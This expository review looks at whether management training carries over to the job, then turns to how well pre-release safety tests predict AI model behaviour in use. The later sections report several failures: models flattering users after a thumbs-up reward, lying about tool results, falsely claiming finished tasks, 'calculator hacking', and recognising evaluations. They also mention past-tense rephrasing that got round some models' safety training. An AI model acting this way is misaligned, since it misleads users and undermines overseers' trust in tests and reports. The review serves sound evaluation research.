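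The effective sample is also much smaller than 17,495 respondents. People in one plant share a management, an order book and perhaps a recent round of layoffs, so their answers rise and fall together, as do the separate measures of climate. The test of laboratory training therefore compares five organisations that received it with two that received no treatment. A bad year at one of those two would have changed the baseline considerably. Bad years may have been common, since scores fell in the untreated organisations for reasons Bowers could not identify.

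Survey feedback went to all levels, while the consultants and trainers worked mainly with the top. The contrast between 58% and 38% may therefore have as much to do with how many people took part as with what they did. Bowers lists this first among the possible reasons for his results. He also admits that he began the study believing in data-based methods, and his institute had long used survey feedback.

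Survey feedback may also have taught people which answers would look like progress, because each group spent a meeting discussing its own scores and answered the same items again a year later. Bowers replied that lower-level groups in the other sites had also received some feedback, without any sign of inflated answers. But he describes that feedback as brief and sometimes superficial, so it is a weak comparison. In the organisations where supervisors received only an envelope of figures, ratings of colleagues' leadership rose without any discussion. The supervisors may have acted on the figures, or people may rate an office more kindly once they know that someone reads the ratings.

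Laboratory training could instead have made participants stricter judges of their organisations. Someone who has just learned what frank communication looks like may give the same office a lower mark than before, even though the office hasn't changed. Bowers objected that such an effect should have appeared everywhere, whereas leadership scores fell only where climate scores fell. But the same people rated both, which weakens his objection, because stricter judges would mark down climate and leadership together. His better argument is that the untreated organisations showed a similar decline, although nobody there had taken a course that might raise their standards.

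Bowers also adjusted statistically for climate. After this adjustment, laboratory training was followed by moderate gains in how managers helped people with their work and got them to cooperate, although support still fell. He concluded that a worsening climate had hidden a real improvement in problem-solving. This is reasonable if the climate worsened for reasons unrelated to the training. But in the causal model Bowers favours, the programme itself changes the climate, so the adjusted results leave out some of the training's bad effects.

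These problems rule out ranking the methods, but they do not undermine the most important result for the comparison with stranger groups. Experienced trainers ran laboratory training with real teams in five organisations, and the surveys showed no general improvement afterwards.

### Feelings or tasks

Managers in the 1960s worked with production figures, grievance rates and sales records. Bowers thought that survey feedback suited them because it presented relations between staff in the same form, as a table from an outside expert covering the past several months. A T-group asked them to accept what one person had noticed in the last ten minutes, which he suspected they found a bit peculiar. The table was also harder to dispute, since the group had supplied the answers itself, and managers still had it afterwards. In Lewin's terms, survey feedback may have done more to unfreeze them than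 the laboratory did.

Remoteness from the work was probably not the main trouble, however, because task process consultation also did badly. It dealt with a team's actual objectives, and the adviser met the supervisor often to get his commitment to them. Yet climate worsened in 59% of groups at the site that Bowers examined closely, nearly as many as with laboratory training. Interpersonal process consultation was further from the work, since it focused on feelings and conflicts much as a T-group does, but it was followed by better leadership across whole organisations.

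Interpersonal process consultation may have outperformed laboratory training because it took place mostly among people who worked together, in the course of their work. Oddly, though, the improvement appeared in the organisations as wholes but not in the top groups that had received the consultation. Small numbers might explain this, or something else may have been improving leadership in those four organisations.

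Margulies and Raia (1968), in *People in Organizations*, describe a team that began with feelings and went on to the work. The employment office of a large southern utility was hiring only one in eight of the applicants it recruited, after a process that took at least four visits. The office had a manager, two supervisors and 15 subordinates. Interviewers were not allowed to discuss applicants with each other. The trainers met the staff for about four hours a week over four months, at first in two groups and later together.

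The early sessions were largely about Mary, the interviewers' supervisor, who kept watch on everyone. By the fifth, her subordinates said they felt much closer to her, though Mary did not think she was acting any differently. When the interviewers finally met the recruiters, it came out that large advertisements in the Sunday paper were swamping the office every Monday, and that each side blamed the other. By the thirteenth session the staff were redesigning the selection process. The trainers said they knew too little about hiring to help with the technical side, so they helped only with how the group went about the work.

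The case had no comparison office, so it is weak evidence about results. But unlike in the training that Bowers studied, the staff went back to their desks between sessions and could discuss what had happened there at the next one. Barbara, one of the interviewers, could describe how Mary had scolded her the day before. A team at a motel would have had to wait until the course was over to find out whether anything had changed. Remote content probably did hold laboratory training back, but more because it was far removed from the group's daily life than because it dealt with feelings.

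### The wrong thing to change

Daniel Katz and Robert Kahn of the University of Michigan made the most general objection in their textbook *The Social Psychology of Organizations* (1966). They argued that an organisation is a system of roles, rules and expectations that outlasts the people in it, so a programme changes the organisation only if it changes some property of the system. Training for individuals or small groups was, in their view, aimed at the wrong target. In *Human Interrelationships and Organizational Behavior*, Katz welcomed the interest in human relations as a correction to seeing organisations as machines, but warned that attention to personal relations does not by itself solve structural problems.

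A manager's laboratory training has to pass through five steps to change his organisation. He has to learn something, retain it after he leaves, and find a use for it in his job. He then has to persuade the people around him to tolerate his new behaviour, and get them to change their own in response. If he starts inviting objections, for example, nothing changes unless someone objects. If each step had a 70% chance of success, independent of the others, only about one manager in six would complete all five. Most follow-up studies did not look past the third or fourth step.

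Practitioners came to a similar view. *OD Technology for the Future* begins its list of basic findings with "the organization is the unit of change", and adds that a group almost certainly qualifies as such a unit if it includes the people who run it.

Bowers agreed with Katz and Kahn that organisations are systems, but he thought his results were evidence against their pessimism about existing methods. He compared more than a dozen possible chains of cause and effect and concluded that the programmes had changed both leadership and climate. Climate is a property of the system, and the programmes had apparently changed it through groups near the top. The climate that people at lower levels experience may largely be the behaviour of the groups above them.

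His statistics only modestly support this conclusion. To see whether climate drove leadership or the reverse, he checked whether either one in the first survey predicted the other in the second. Neither was the better predictor, so he inferred that the programme had caused changes in both. But changes in climate accounted for 25% of the variation between groups in how much more helpful managers became with the work, and adding the type of programme raised this only to 26%. Climate and leadership in these companies therefore changed together mostly for reasons other than the programmes.

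The questionnaire also asked people what kind of leadership they would like. Changes in these preferences were more closely related to the type of programme, whereas what leaders did was more closely related to changes in climate. This is roughly what one would expect if a programme can teach people to prefer a different way of working but the surrounding organisation determines how far they can practise it.

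The strong form of Katz and Kahn's claim, that nobody can change a system by working on groups, goes further than the evidence. The evidence supports a more limited claim, that a programme can change an organisation only if it alters the conditions that some members set for others. This helps explain the results for Fleishman's foremen, whose superiors set those conditions. It also helps explain why training a manager among strangers did little to change the organisation, since the manager usually had too little power over those conditions. Later researchers tried to measure such conditions directly, under the name of transfer climate.

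The people at the top had the most power over their organisations. In *Your CEO and Natural Team Training*, R. Wayne Boss cites research concluding that efforts at change are bound to fail without the chief executive's full support. Bowers found something similar at lower levels. Support from the two levels of management above a group, measured in a survey at the start of a project, did predict a better group climate in the second survey a year later. If that is right, the laboratory training in his study had a particular problem, because it went to the top groups, whose support the rest of the organisation needed, and afterwards the members of those groups were less supportive of one another.

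## What makes training carry over to a job?

Support from a trainee's superiors is one of several influences that researchers have proposed to explain why some training carries over and some does not. In 1988 Timothy Baldwin and J. Kevin Ford reviewed the research and arranged these influences in a model. The model was still in use more than twenty years later, when Grossman (2011) organised a review around it.

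The model has three inputs: the trainee's ability, personality and motivation; the design of the training, including its content and the way people practise; and the work environment, including support from superiors and colleagues and chances to use what the course taught. All three affect how much a person learns and retains, which in turn affects the two outcomes, generalisation and maintenance. The trainee and the work environment also affect these outcomes directly, while the design of the training can affect them only through what the person has learned. For example, a manager may learn how to run a meeting but lack the motivation to apply it, or move to a job with no meetings to run.

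Two of the inputs are Lewin's person and environment under other names. The model gives them no weights, so nobody can use it to calculate how much of a course will carry over. It also doesn't specify what a person takes from one setting to another, which psychologists had been arguing about since the start of the century.

### Rectangles and underwater targets

Many teachers in the nineteenth century believed that studying a hard subject strengthened the mind in general. They expected Latin to improve all reasoning and laboratory work to improve all observation. In *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, Thorndike and Woodworth (1901) tested this idea on much smaller skills. People guessed the areas of paper rectangles between 10 and 100 square centimetres and were told the true area after each guess. Some made one to two thousand guesses. Before and after practice, they also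 judged other shapes, such as triangles, without being corrected.

People improved less on the other shapes than on the rectangles, and some did not improve on the tests at all. Errors could differ even between neighbouring sizes. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for an area of 41 and half that for an area of 42. With ten guesses at each size, a single jump like this could be chance, but Thorndike and Woodworth calculated that four of six series had far too many large jumps for chance to explain.

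Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice on one task helps with another only where the two share elements. Thorndike later gave the example that getting better at addition makes people better at multiplication because multiplication contains addition. On this account, a manager would carry over from a T-group only what it has in common with a meeting at work. In both, people interrupt each other round a table, but the T-group has no agenda, deadline or boss.

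Charles Judd's 1908 experiment suggested that people could carry over something more general than particular movements. *Refraction of light in water* (Glessmer, 2016) retells how children threw darts at an underwater target, which appears to be somewhere other than where it is because light bends at the surface. Half of them also learned about refraction. Both groups did equally well at the depth where they practised, but the children who understood refraction did much better when the depth changed. Both groups had practised the same throws, so movements common to both depths cannot explain the difference.

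The two accounts overlap, because Thorndike counted general principles and ideas of method among the elements that tasks can share. One of his participants seems to have noticed a tendency to err in one direction and corrected for it with every shape. But if a shared element can be anything from a finger movement to a law of physics, the theory can explain any result afterwards. It is useful only when researchers specify the elements in advance. The National Academies describe a later study by Singley and Anderson, of people learning text editors, that supported the shared-elements account. The Academies also point out that no course can anticipate everything a person will meet on the job, which is a good reason to teach principles as well.

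Varied practice may also prepare people for the unexpected. *The State of Transfer of Training Research* (Baldwin, Ford and Blume, 2017) describes a study of a college baseball team in which every batter faced 45 practice pitches a day. Some faced 15 fastballs, then 15 curveballs, then 15 changeups. Others faced the same pitches in mixed order, without knowing which was coming next. The batters who practised one type of pitch at a time got more hits in practice, but those who practised in mixed order did better in games. As with Judd's children, no one could have told from the practice scores who would do better once conditions changed.

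### Eighty-nine studies of transfer at work

*Transfer of Training* (Blume, Ford and colleagues, 2010) is a meta-analysis, which statistically pools the results of 89 training studies. Trainees transferred more of what they had learned if they had greater cognitive ability, conscientiousness or motivation, or a supportive work environment. QIC-WD's *Training Transfer* (2022), a summary of this and other meta-analyses for child welfare agencies, adds that people transferred more if they knew more at the end of the course or had attended voluntarily. Age, gender, education and experience made no significant difference.

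Blume and colleagues also compared training in closed skills, which have one right procedure, with training in open skills, which require people to judge what to do. Using a piece of software is a closed skill, and leadership is an open one. Most of the influences they examined, including motivation and the work environment, were more strongly related to transfer when the training taught open skills. A likely reason is that people have more choice about whether to use an open skill. A supervisor who has learned to invite objections can decide not to, whereas a clerk who has learned new accounting software has to follow its procedure for it to work.

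T-groups taught a more open skill than almost any other course. Transfer from laboratory training therefore probably depended more on the participant's motivation and on conditions back at work than transfer from most other training did. This does not mean that open skills transfer less on average.

The strength of the links between these influences and transfer also depends on who measures them. According to QIC-WD, researchers most often ask trainees how much they use a skill or how far it has helped, for example whether they agree that the quality of their work has improved. If a trainee also describes on the same form how supportive her boss is, a good mood or a wish to be consistent could raise both answers. Blume and colleagues found that taking both measures from the same source on the same occasion consistently inflated the relationships. The relationships are weaker when, say, the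 trainee describes the boss and a colleague later reports on the trainee's use of the skill.

Even without this inflation, a correlation would not show whether a company could improve transfer by acting on it. Trainees with supportive bosses transfer more of what they learn, but persuading an unsupportive boss to take an interest may not bring the same benefit. Baldwin and colleagues report that interventions before or after training had only small effects in the meta-analysis.

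### A hundred fast-food restaurants

Georgenson (1982), in *The Problem of Transfer Calls for Partnership*, gives the example of Susan, who takes a company course on appraising staff. Her own manager appraises her less thoroughly than the course recommends. Nobody praises her for using the new method, and she gets criticised for work she left unfinished while filling in the forms. Georgenson expects her to go back to her old method before long.

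Rouiller and Goldstein (1993) used the term transfer climate for the features of a workplace that help or hinder people in using what they have learned. These include cues, such as a superior who reminds people of a new procedure, and consequences, such as praise or ridicule for trying it. Rouiller and Goldstein studied a franchise with more than a hundred fast-food restaurants in one metropolitan area. After training, new managers went to restaurants with different climates. Those in restaurants with a more positive climate received better ratings for the behaviour the course had taught. Managers who had learned more on the course also performed better.

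These managers were new to their restaurants and had not had years to shape the climate. That makes the result somewhat more convincing than that of Hand and colleagues, whose managers judged the climate of an organisation they already belonged to. But any new manager, trained or not, may do well in a well-run restaurant. The study compared trained managers only with each other, so it cannot rule this out.

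Measuring the same people before and after training avoids part of this problem. In another company, supervisors rated trainees' skills both times. Trainees improved more in a division with a better climate, and also if they had more support from their peers. Those with supportive peers in a poor climate transferred as much of their training to the job as those in a good climate. This suggests that a few supportive colleagues can make up for an unhelpful organisation, which would help explain why change lasted better among people who trained with their co-workers than among those who trained with strangers. However, divisions differ in many ways besides climate, and those differences may account for some of the gap in improvement between them.

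The researchers in that company chose not to rely on trainees' own descriptions of their workplace. Machin (2004), in *Assessing the antecedents of transfer intentions in a training context*, gives a reason for this caution. After adjusting for trainees' general tendencies towards positive and negative feelings, Machin found that no aspect of the workplace climate they reported was significantly related to their confidence before the course, and only one, positive reinforcement, was related to their motivation. Cheerful people may simply describe their workplaces more kindly. Machin also left open the possibility that a good workplace makes people cheerful, in which case the adjustment removes some of the climate's real effect.

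### Working while somebody watches

Supervisors' ratings and tests can also differ because people behave differently when they know they are being measured. Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli (1988) found that supermarket cashiers' speed in a short test was a poor predictor of their speed on ordinary shifts. They called speed in the test maximum performance and speed on shifts typical performance. Performance is closer to the maximum when people know they are being evaluated, accept an instruction to do their best, and have to keep it up only briefly. Nearly everyone tries hard in those conditions, so the results mainly reflect ability, whereas results over an ordinary week also reflect how much effort people choose to make.

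Klehe and Anderson (2007), in *Working Hard and Working Smart*, tested this explanation in an experiment with 138 students. Each spent an hour and a half alone at a computer, looking up prices on two hardware retailers' websites. The work was so dull that eight other students left. The computer had games and unrestricted internet access, and it recorded what the students did. After about 45 minutes, the experimenter came in and watched for five minutes, telling any student who asked that this was just a check on how things were going.

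| | Before | While watched | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent on the task | 70% | 82% | 59% |
| Task-related clicks per minute | 9.5 | 10.6 | 7.9 |
| Correct prices per minute | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Score for efficient searching | 1.29 | 1.20 | 1.37 |

The students found about a third more prices per minute while someone watched than they had before. They did so by working harder, since their search methods were no more efficient than usual. When no one was watching any more, they spent less time on the task than they had at the start.

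Observation also changed who did best. Output in the two unwatched periods correlated at 0.73, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship, but output while watched correlated at only 0.49 with output afterwards. Part of the drop may be because the observation lasted only five minutes, which is a small sample of anyone's work. But the pattern fits the theory. A test of relevant knowledge predicted output better when the experimenter was in the room, and time on task predicted it better when the students were alone.

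A role play at the end of a course measures something close to maximum performance, and so does a T-group, where a dozen people are waiting to comment on what a manager does. Observing the manager's meetings at work may get no closer to typical behaviour, because the manager will probably try harder while being watched. The co-workers' reports that Bunker collected had other faults, but they covered months when nobody was obviously being tested.

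Measuring both what people can do and what they usually do helps to locate a failure. If a supervisor can give good feedback when asked but seldom does, more lessons in giving feedback will probably achieve little. If she can't do it even when she tries, she either never learned the skill or has lost it, and a more supportive manager will not be enough.

### Where the 10% comes from

Georgenson's article is best known today for the claim that only 10% of training transfers to the job, which many books and papers repeat. *Separating Transfer-of-Training Fact from Fiction* (2013), a blog for trainers, credits Fitzpatrick and Thalheimer with tracing the claim to this article.

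Georgenson, who managed product development at Xerox Learning Systems, opened his article by asking readers how often they had heard training directors worry about transfer. He then quoted a director who "would estimate that only 10 percent" of what people learn in the classroom shows up as changed behaviour. He gave no name or company for the director, who may have been invented to introduce the article. He offered no data for the figure and did not discuss it further. The article was about how to get managers to support what their staff had learned.

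The number spread anyway. Grossman repeated it as an estimate in an academic journal in 2011. That same year, Ford, of Michigan State University, and two co-authors published a paper whose title called it "the ten percent delusion".

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (2003) pooled studies of training in organisations and found that the average effect on behaviour at work was about as large as the average effect on learning. The effects were 0.62 standard deviations for behaviour and 0.63 for learning, where a standard deviation measures how much people ordinarily differ from one another. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.62 puts the average trained person ahead of about 73% of untrained people. If only a tenth of learning reached the job, one would expect a much smaller effect on behaviour than on learning, so the available evidence does not suggest that so little carries over.

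These results do not show that nearly everything transfers, either. The learning and behaviour figures come from overlapping but different sets of studies, and companies that measure behaviour may also train more carefully. An effect in standard deviations also does not measure how much of a course's content trainees use, since a trainee who uses only one technique out of ten, but uses it every day, could improve a great deal.

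*A Meta-Analytic Integration of What Matters in Training Transfer* (Hughes, 2016) cites estimates that people lose between 52% and 92% of what they learn within a year. Even the upper estimate does not confirm the 10% claim, because forgetting a skill is different from remembering it and not using it. A single percentage for all training is probably not worth looking for, because it would have to cover a software procedure that people use every day, an emergency drill they hope never to use, and a new way of listening to subordinates.

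### Which conditions have support

Baldwin and colleagues think there are now enough studies showing that support predicts transfer, and too few on how to create that support. They also want researchers to find out what companies hold trainers accountable for. A trainer whose employer judges a course by how much trainees enjoyed it has little reason to investigate what they do six months later.

*Transfer of Training* (Ford, Baldwin and Prasad, 2018) calls for studies that follow how transfer develops. A single measurement can easily mislead. Baldwin and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which people scored worse on a standard skills test the longer they had been back from training, but their supervisors' ratings of how well they generalised the skills did not fall. People may have kept up the parts of the skill their jobs required and lost the rest, or their supervisors may have been lenient.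 A single early check would also have missed the delayed gain that Hand and colleagues found.

The research supports the following conditions for transfer, some of them better than others:

- The trainee is able, conscientious and motivated, and finishes the course having learned a good deal. Meta-analyses support this across many kinds of training.
- Superiors and colleagues support the new behaviour. Many studies point this way, especially for open skills, but most are correlational, and trainees' own ratings exaggerate the link.
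- The job shares specific elements with the practice, or the trainee understands a principle that covers the differences. The clearest evidence comes from experiments on small, well-defined tasks.
- Practice varies in ways that resemble the variety of the job. The evidence comes mostly from research on learning in education and sport, and less from workplaces.

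## How well do safety tests predict what AI models do after release?

Research on managers mostly examined whether what they had learned carried over to work. AI developers also need to know how well a low rate of misbehaviour in tests predicts a low rate in use, because test results are nearly all the evidence they have about a model until people start using it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance on tests before release "does not reliably predict real-world utility or risk". More than 100 experts contributed to the report, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. The report gives three reasons for the gap. Many tests do not measure what they are supposed to, for example because a model can find a shortcut to the answer of a multiple-choice question. Test scores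 also don't reliably predict how a model behaves with real users. And testers cannot think of every way in which a model might fail. For example, putting a harmful request into the past tense has been enough to get round some models' safety training.

Bengio and colleagues cite a study of models that researchers had trained to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a false belief or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard tests hardly changed. This is good evidence that a serious change in a model can leave its standard scores almost unaffected. It is weaker evidence about behaviour after release, because the researchers found the errors in their own experiment. In another study, which covered more than 300,000 real medical interactions, models with strong test scores still gave some unsafe or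 ambiguous answers, but a high score does not imply that a model will give none.

The phrase "does not reliably predict" leaves open how large the gap is and whether some tests predict better than others. Finding out requires measuring the same behaviour before and after release, as researchers at the developer OpenAI did in 2026. Two earlier cases help explain what researchers have to get right in such a comparison.

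### An update that users liked

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company could see there was a problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. The restoration took about a day.

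Before release, the model had done well on OpenAI's standard sets of test questions, including those on behaviour. In an A/B test, where a small number of users got the new version while others kept the old one, those who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the model.

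The A/B test took place in ordinary use, so an artificial setting cannot explain why it failed to reveal the problem. The test measured whether people liked the answers, and the update's training had added a reward for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. In an early assessment, OpenAI said this reward had helped weaken the one that kept sycophancy in check. Flattery could therefore raise both the model's reward in training and its score in the test. Approval was also a poor measure of benefit for Krumm's insurance agents, who gave their laboratory top marks on the last day, although the people around them saw no difference eight weeks later.

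### The user's half of the conversation

A test can also mislead by leaving out the person who will use the model. Bean, Payne and colleagues studied this with 1,298 people in the United Kingdom between August and October 2024, and published the results in February 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who develops a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right response to each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

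Participants played the patient and were randomly assigned to consult one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge. When given the full scenario directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. Participants who consulted the models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. Those without a model named a relevant condition more often and chose the right action about as often.

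Information was lost in both directions between participants and models. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. A relevant condition came up in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but many participants left it out of their final answer. The models typically suggested about two conditions, of which only a third were right, and participants were not very good at identifying the right ones. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and one was correctly told to seek emergency care while the other was advised to lie down in a dark room.

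Scores on exam questions about the same conditions did not predict these failures. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. The simulated patients did better than the human participants, and their results for each scenario were only weakly related to people's choice of action and unrelated to the conditions people named.

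The participants were not ill, and newer models have since replaced all three they used, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's chatbots. The experiment is still a useful warning about test design. Asking a model questions directly tests whether its answers are correct, but a patient also has to describe the problem and decide what to do with the answer. A model simulating a patient may not make the mistakes real patients make.

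### Replaying real conversations

The 2026 study at OpenAI avoids invented users by starting from things that real users wrote. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, call their method deployment simulation. It has five steps:

1. From recent conversations with a model already in use, the testers pick user messages at random. They keep each conversation up to that message and remove everything after it.
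2. The new model, which is not yet on release, writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
4. A grader, which is another language model with fixed instructions, checks each reply for every known kind of misbehaviour. The proportion of replies that it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the testers run the same grader over real conversations with the new model and compare its results with the forecast.

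Most safety evaluations stop before the fifth step. Williams and colleagues carried it out on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after automatically removing identifying information. The conversations were with the versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 that reason before they answer. The team excluded business customers, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models.

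The team tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as hate or help with a violent crime. The others included inventing facts, lying about what a tool had returned and falsely claiming to have finished a task. The team made its forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively, but fixed those for GPT-5.4 before looking at what had happened.

Two simpler methods served as comparisons for the simulation. One used OpenAI's existing tests built from real requests that had previously led a model to misbehave. The other assumed that each rate would be the same as for the previous model.

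### How much of a test improvement appeared in use?

Williams and colleagues also give results for old and new models both on difficult prompts and in use, which allows a more direct look at evaluation gains. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, scores on the difficult prompts improved for eight of the nine kinds of harmful content tested. The score for the ninth, extremism, stayed at zero.

| Harmful content | Unsafe answers to difficult prompts | Change | Unsafe replies per 100,000 in use | Change |
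|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content involving minors | 8.7% → 0.9% | −90% | 9.4 → 7.2 | −23% |
| Hate | 15.9% → 2.1% | −87% | 38.0 → 17.8 | −53% |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 16.3% → 7.7% | −53% | 23.6 → 13.2 | −44% |
| Violent wrongdoing | 4.1% → 2.1% | −49% | 19.7 → 24.9 | +26% |
| Sexual content | 6.6% → 3.9% | −41% | 53.0 → 88.7 | +67% |
| Graphic violence | 14.5% → 9.1% | −37% | 11.3 → 11.4 | +1% |
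| Harassment | 29.4% → 19.0% | −35% | 70.4 → 56.0 | −20% |
| Self-harm | 7.2% → 4.7% | −35% | 5.5 → 5.0 | −9% |

Five of the eight rates fell in use, all by a smaller proportion than in the test. The rate for violence hardly changed, and the other two rose. With GPT-5.4, the test scores improved for only two kinds of content. Unsafe answers about self-harm fell by 72% in the test and 26% in use, while those about non-violent wrongdoing fell to zero in the test but by only 14% in use.

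These figures come from two releases, and some rates are so low that part of a change may be due to chance. People may also have asked GPT-5.2 different things than they asked GPT-5.1. But there is good reason to expect difficult prompts to exaggerate changes between models. OpenAI builds these tests around cases that its existing models handle badly, and warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". A later model may do much better on those prompts and still fail on others. Its developer may also have fixed the hardest cases but not the more common, milder ones.

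Developers still report gains of this kind. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than the older GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests from real use and from people who deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour. That is good reason to think Astra handles difficult requests better, but the figures for the earlier models suggest that the improvement in everyday use could be much smaller.

### Better on direction than on rates

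A developer deciding whether to release a model may mainly want to know which kinds of misbehaviour will become more common. Across the three releases, the rate of some kind of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. The case the simulation got wrong was sexual content in GPT-5.2, which the difficult prompts also got wrong.

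The difference between the methods is a little less impressive on closer inspection. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where no model had given an unsafe answer in the test. A score of zero for every model cannot predict an increase or a decrease, so Williams and colleagues reasonably counted it as a failure to predict. When they also included the small changes, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

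The simulation can also forecast the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might produce a forecast of 15 or about 7. Forecast and observed rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This correlation overstates the forecasts' accuracy, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. A forecaster who knew only that models invent facts far more often than they praise extremists would already achieve some correlation.

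Assuming no change is therefore the harder baseline to beat, and the simulation did not beat it overall. For GPT-5.4, the simulation came closer to the observed rate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse. The score measures how surprising the observed count would be if the forecast were correct, so large errors about common misbehaviour affect it most. The table shows some of the results, in flagged replies per 100,000.

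| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, which nobody could have learned from the previous model's rate. It also predicted that the model would invent facts half as often as before, but the model did so more often. Without that one error, the overall comparison would have favoured the simulation.

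Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation had a smaller error than the forecast of no change for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for only 3 of the other 9. But a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on rates selected because they changed a lot, and the developer does not know before release which rates those will be.

The team registered their forecasts publicly on 6 March 2026, before releasing GPT-5.4. They then improved the simulation and filed new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The March forecasts did not beat either of the simpler methods by more than chance could explain. The April forecasts did beat those based on the difficult prompts, scoring better for eight of the nine kinds of harmful content, but their lead over the assumption of no change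 could still have been chance. After seeing the results, the team corrected an error that had made the difficult prompts look less accurate than they were. The simulation then scored better for only six of the nine kinds, and because the correction came so late, the team don't treat the final figures as confirmation. On this evidence the simulation is useful for finding which behaviours deserve attention, but for most individual rates the previous model's figure is about as good a guess.

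### Off by a factor of 21

The largest miss was what Williams and colleagues call calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool to do a sum but behaves as though it had searched for information. GPT-5.1 was the first model to do this, and OpenAI had not been looking for it. The team later found the behaviour by running their automated audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1, so they could have caught it in time.

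For GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the grader found 35.2 after release, about 21 times as many. The forecast also got the direction of change wrong, implying a fall of about 85% from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 when the rate in fact more than tripled. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have been wrong by a factor of only 3.2.

There are two ways in which a replay can go wrong. People may have different conversations with the new model than with the old one, or the model may behave differently in the simulation than in the real product. To separate these errors, Williams and colleagues ran a second simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 replied to conversations that people had actually had with GPT-5.4. Comparing the two simulations isolates the effect of changed conversations, because the model and the artificial environment are the same in both.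 Comparing the second simulation with real use isolates the effect of the environment. The two effects multiply:

observed rate / forecast = (second simulation / forecast) × (observed rate / second simulation)

Changes in the conversations alone would have produced an error of about 2.5 times at most. The error for calculator hacking was 21 times, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight (21 / 2.5 = 8.4). The team suspect the main cause was that they generated the simulated replies with different software from that used to serve real users, a difference they have since removed. Calculator hacking also depends on a browser tool, and if the browser worked differently in the simulation, that could easily have changed how often the model misused it.

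OpenAI considers this good news, because engineers can fix an environment more easily than they can predict what people will ask. That seems right for this release, but GPT-5.4 was a chatbot much like GPT-5.2. A model with new abilities might attract very different requests, and Williams and colleagues caution that their results do not cover such a case. Even for a single model, rates often varied more from week to week than they typically did between successive models. The team now think they should have used only the most recent conversations, but the models' standing instructions changed during that time, which makes the comparison uncertain.

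### Which conversations look like tests?

A model may also recognise an unrealistic environment as a test. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own conversations and tasks and asked whether each came from real use or from an evaluation. It labelled 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of simulated ones as evaluations. For conventional tests, the share ranged from 98.9% to 100%.

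The model's reasoning suggested that it mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests seem to have come from people trying out the chatbot or wanting help with schoolwork. The team also searched the reasoning the model had written while working, to see how often it thought about being tested without being asked. The model mentioned that this might be a test of its behaviour in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones, compared with 26.8% of runs in a set of tests for scheming (covertly pursuing goals that developers or users would not approve of).

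The simulated conversations in this comparison were GPT-5.2's replies to its own earlier users, so they were about as realistic as a simulation can be. The conventional tests included mathematics competitions and coding exercises, but not the difficult prompts from real users, which had given worse forecasts than the simulation. OpenAI notes that many of its own tests use real requests and so avoid this problem. The results therefore show that replayed conversations are hard to tell from real ones, but not that this is why they gave better forecasts. Researchers have tested separately whether recognising a test changes what a model does.

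### Agents need a world to act in

Agent sessions are harder to replay than chats, which require little more than the text. An agent may take hundreds of steps, and each tool result affects what it does next. The files and websites it used may have changed by the time of the replay. Letting an unreleased model work on live systems would also risk the damage that the test is supposed to prevent.

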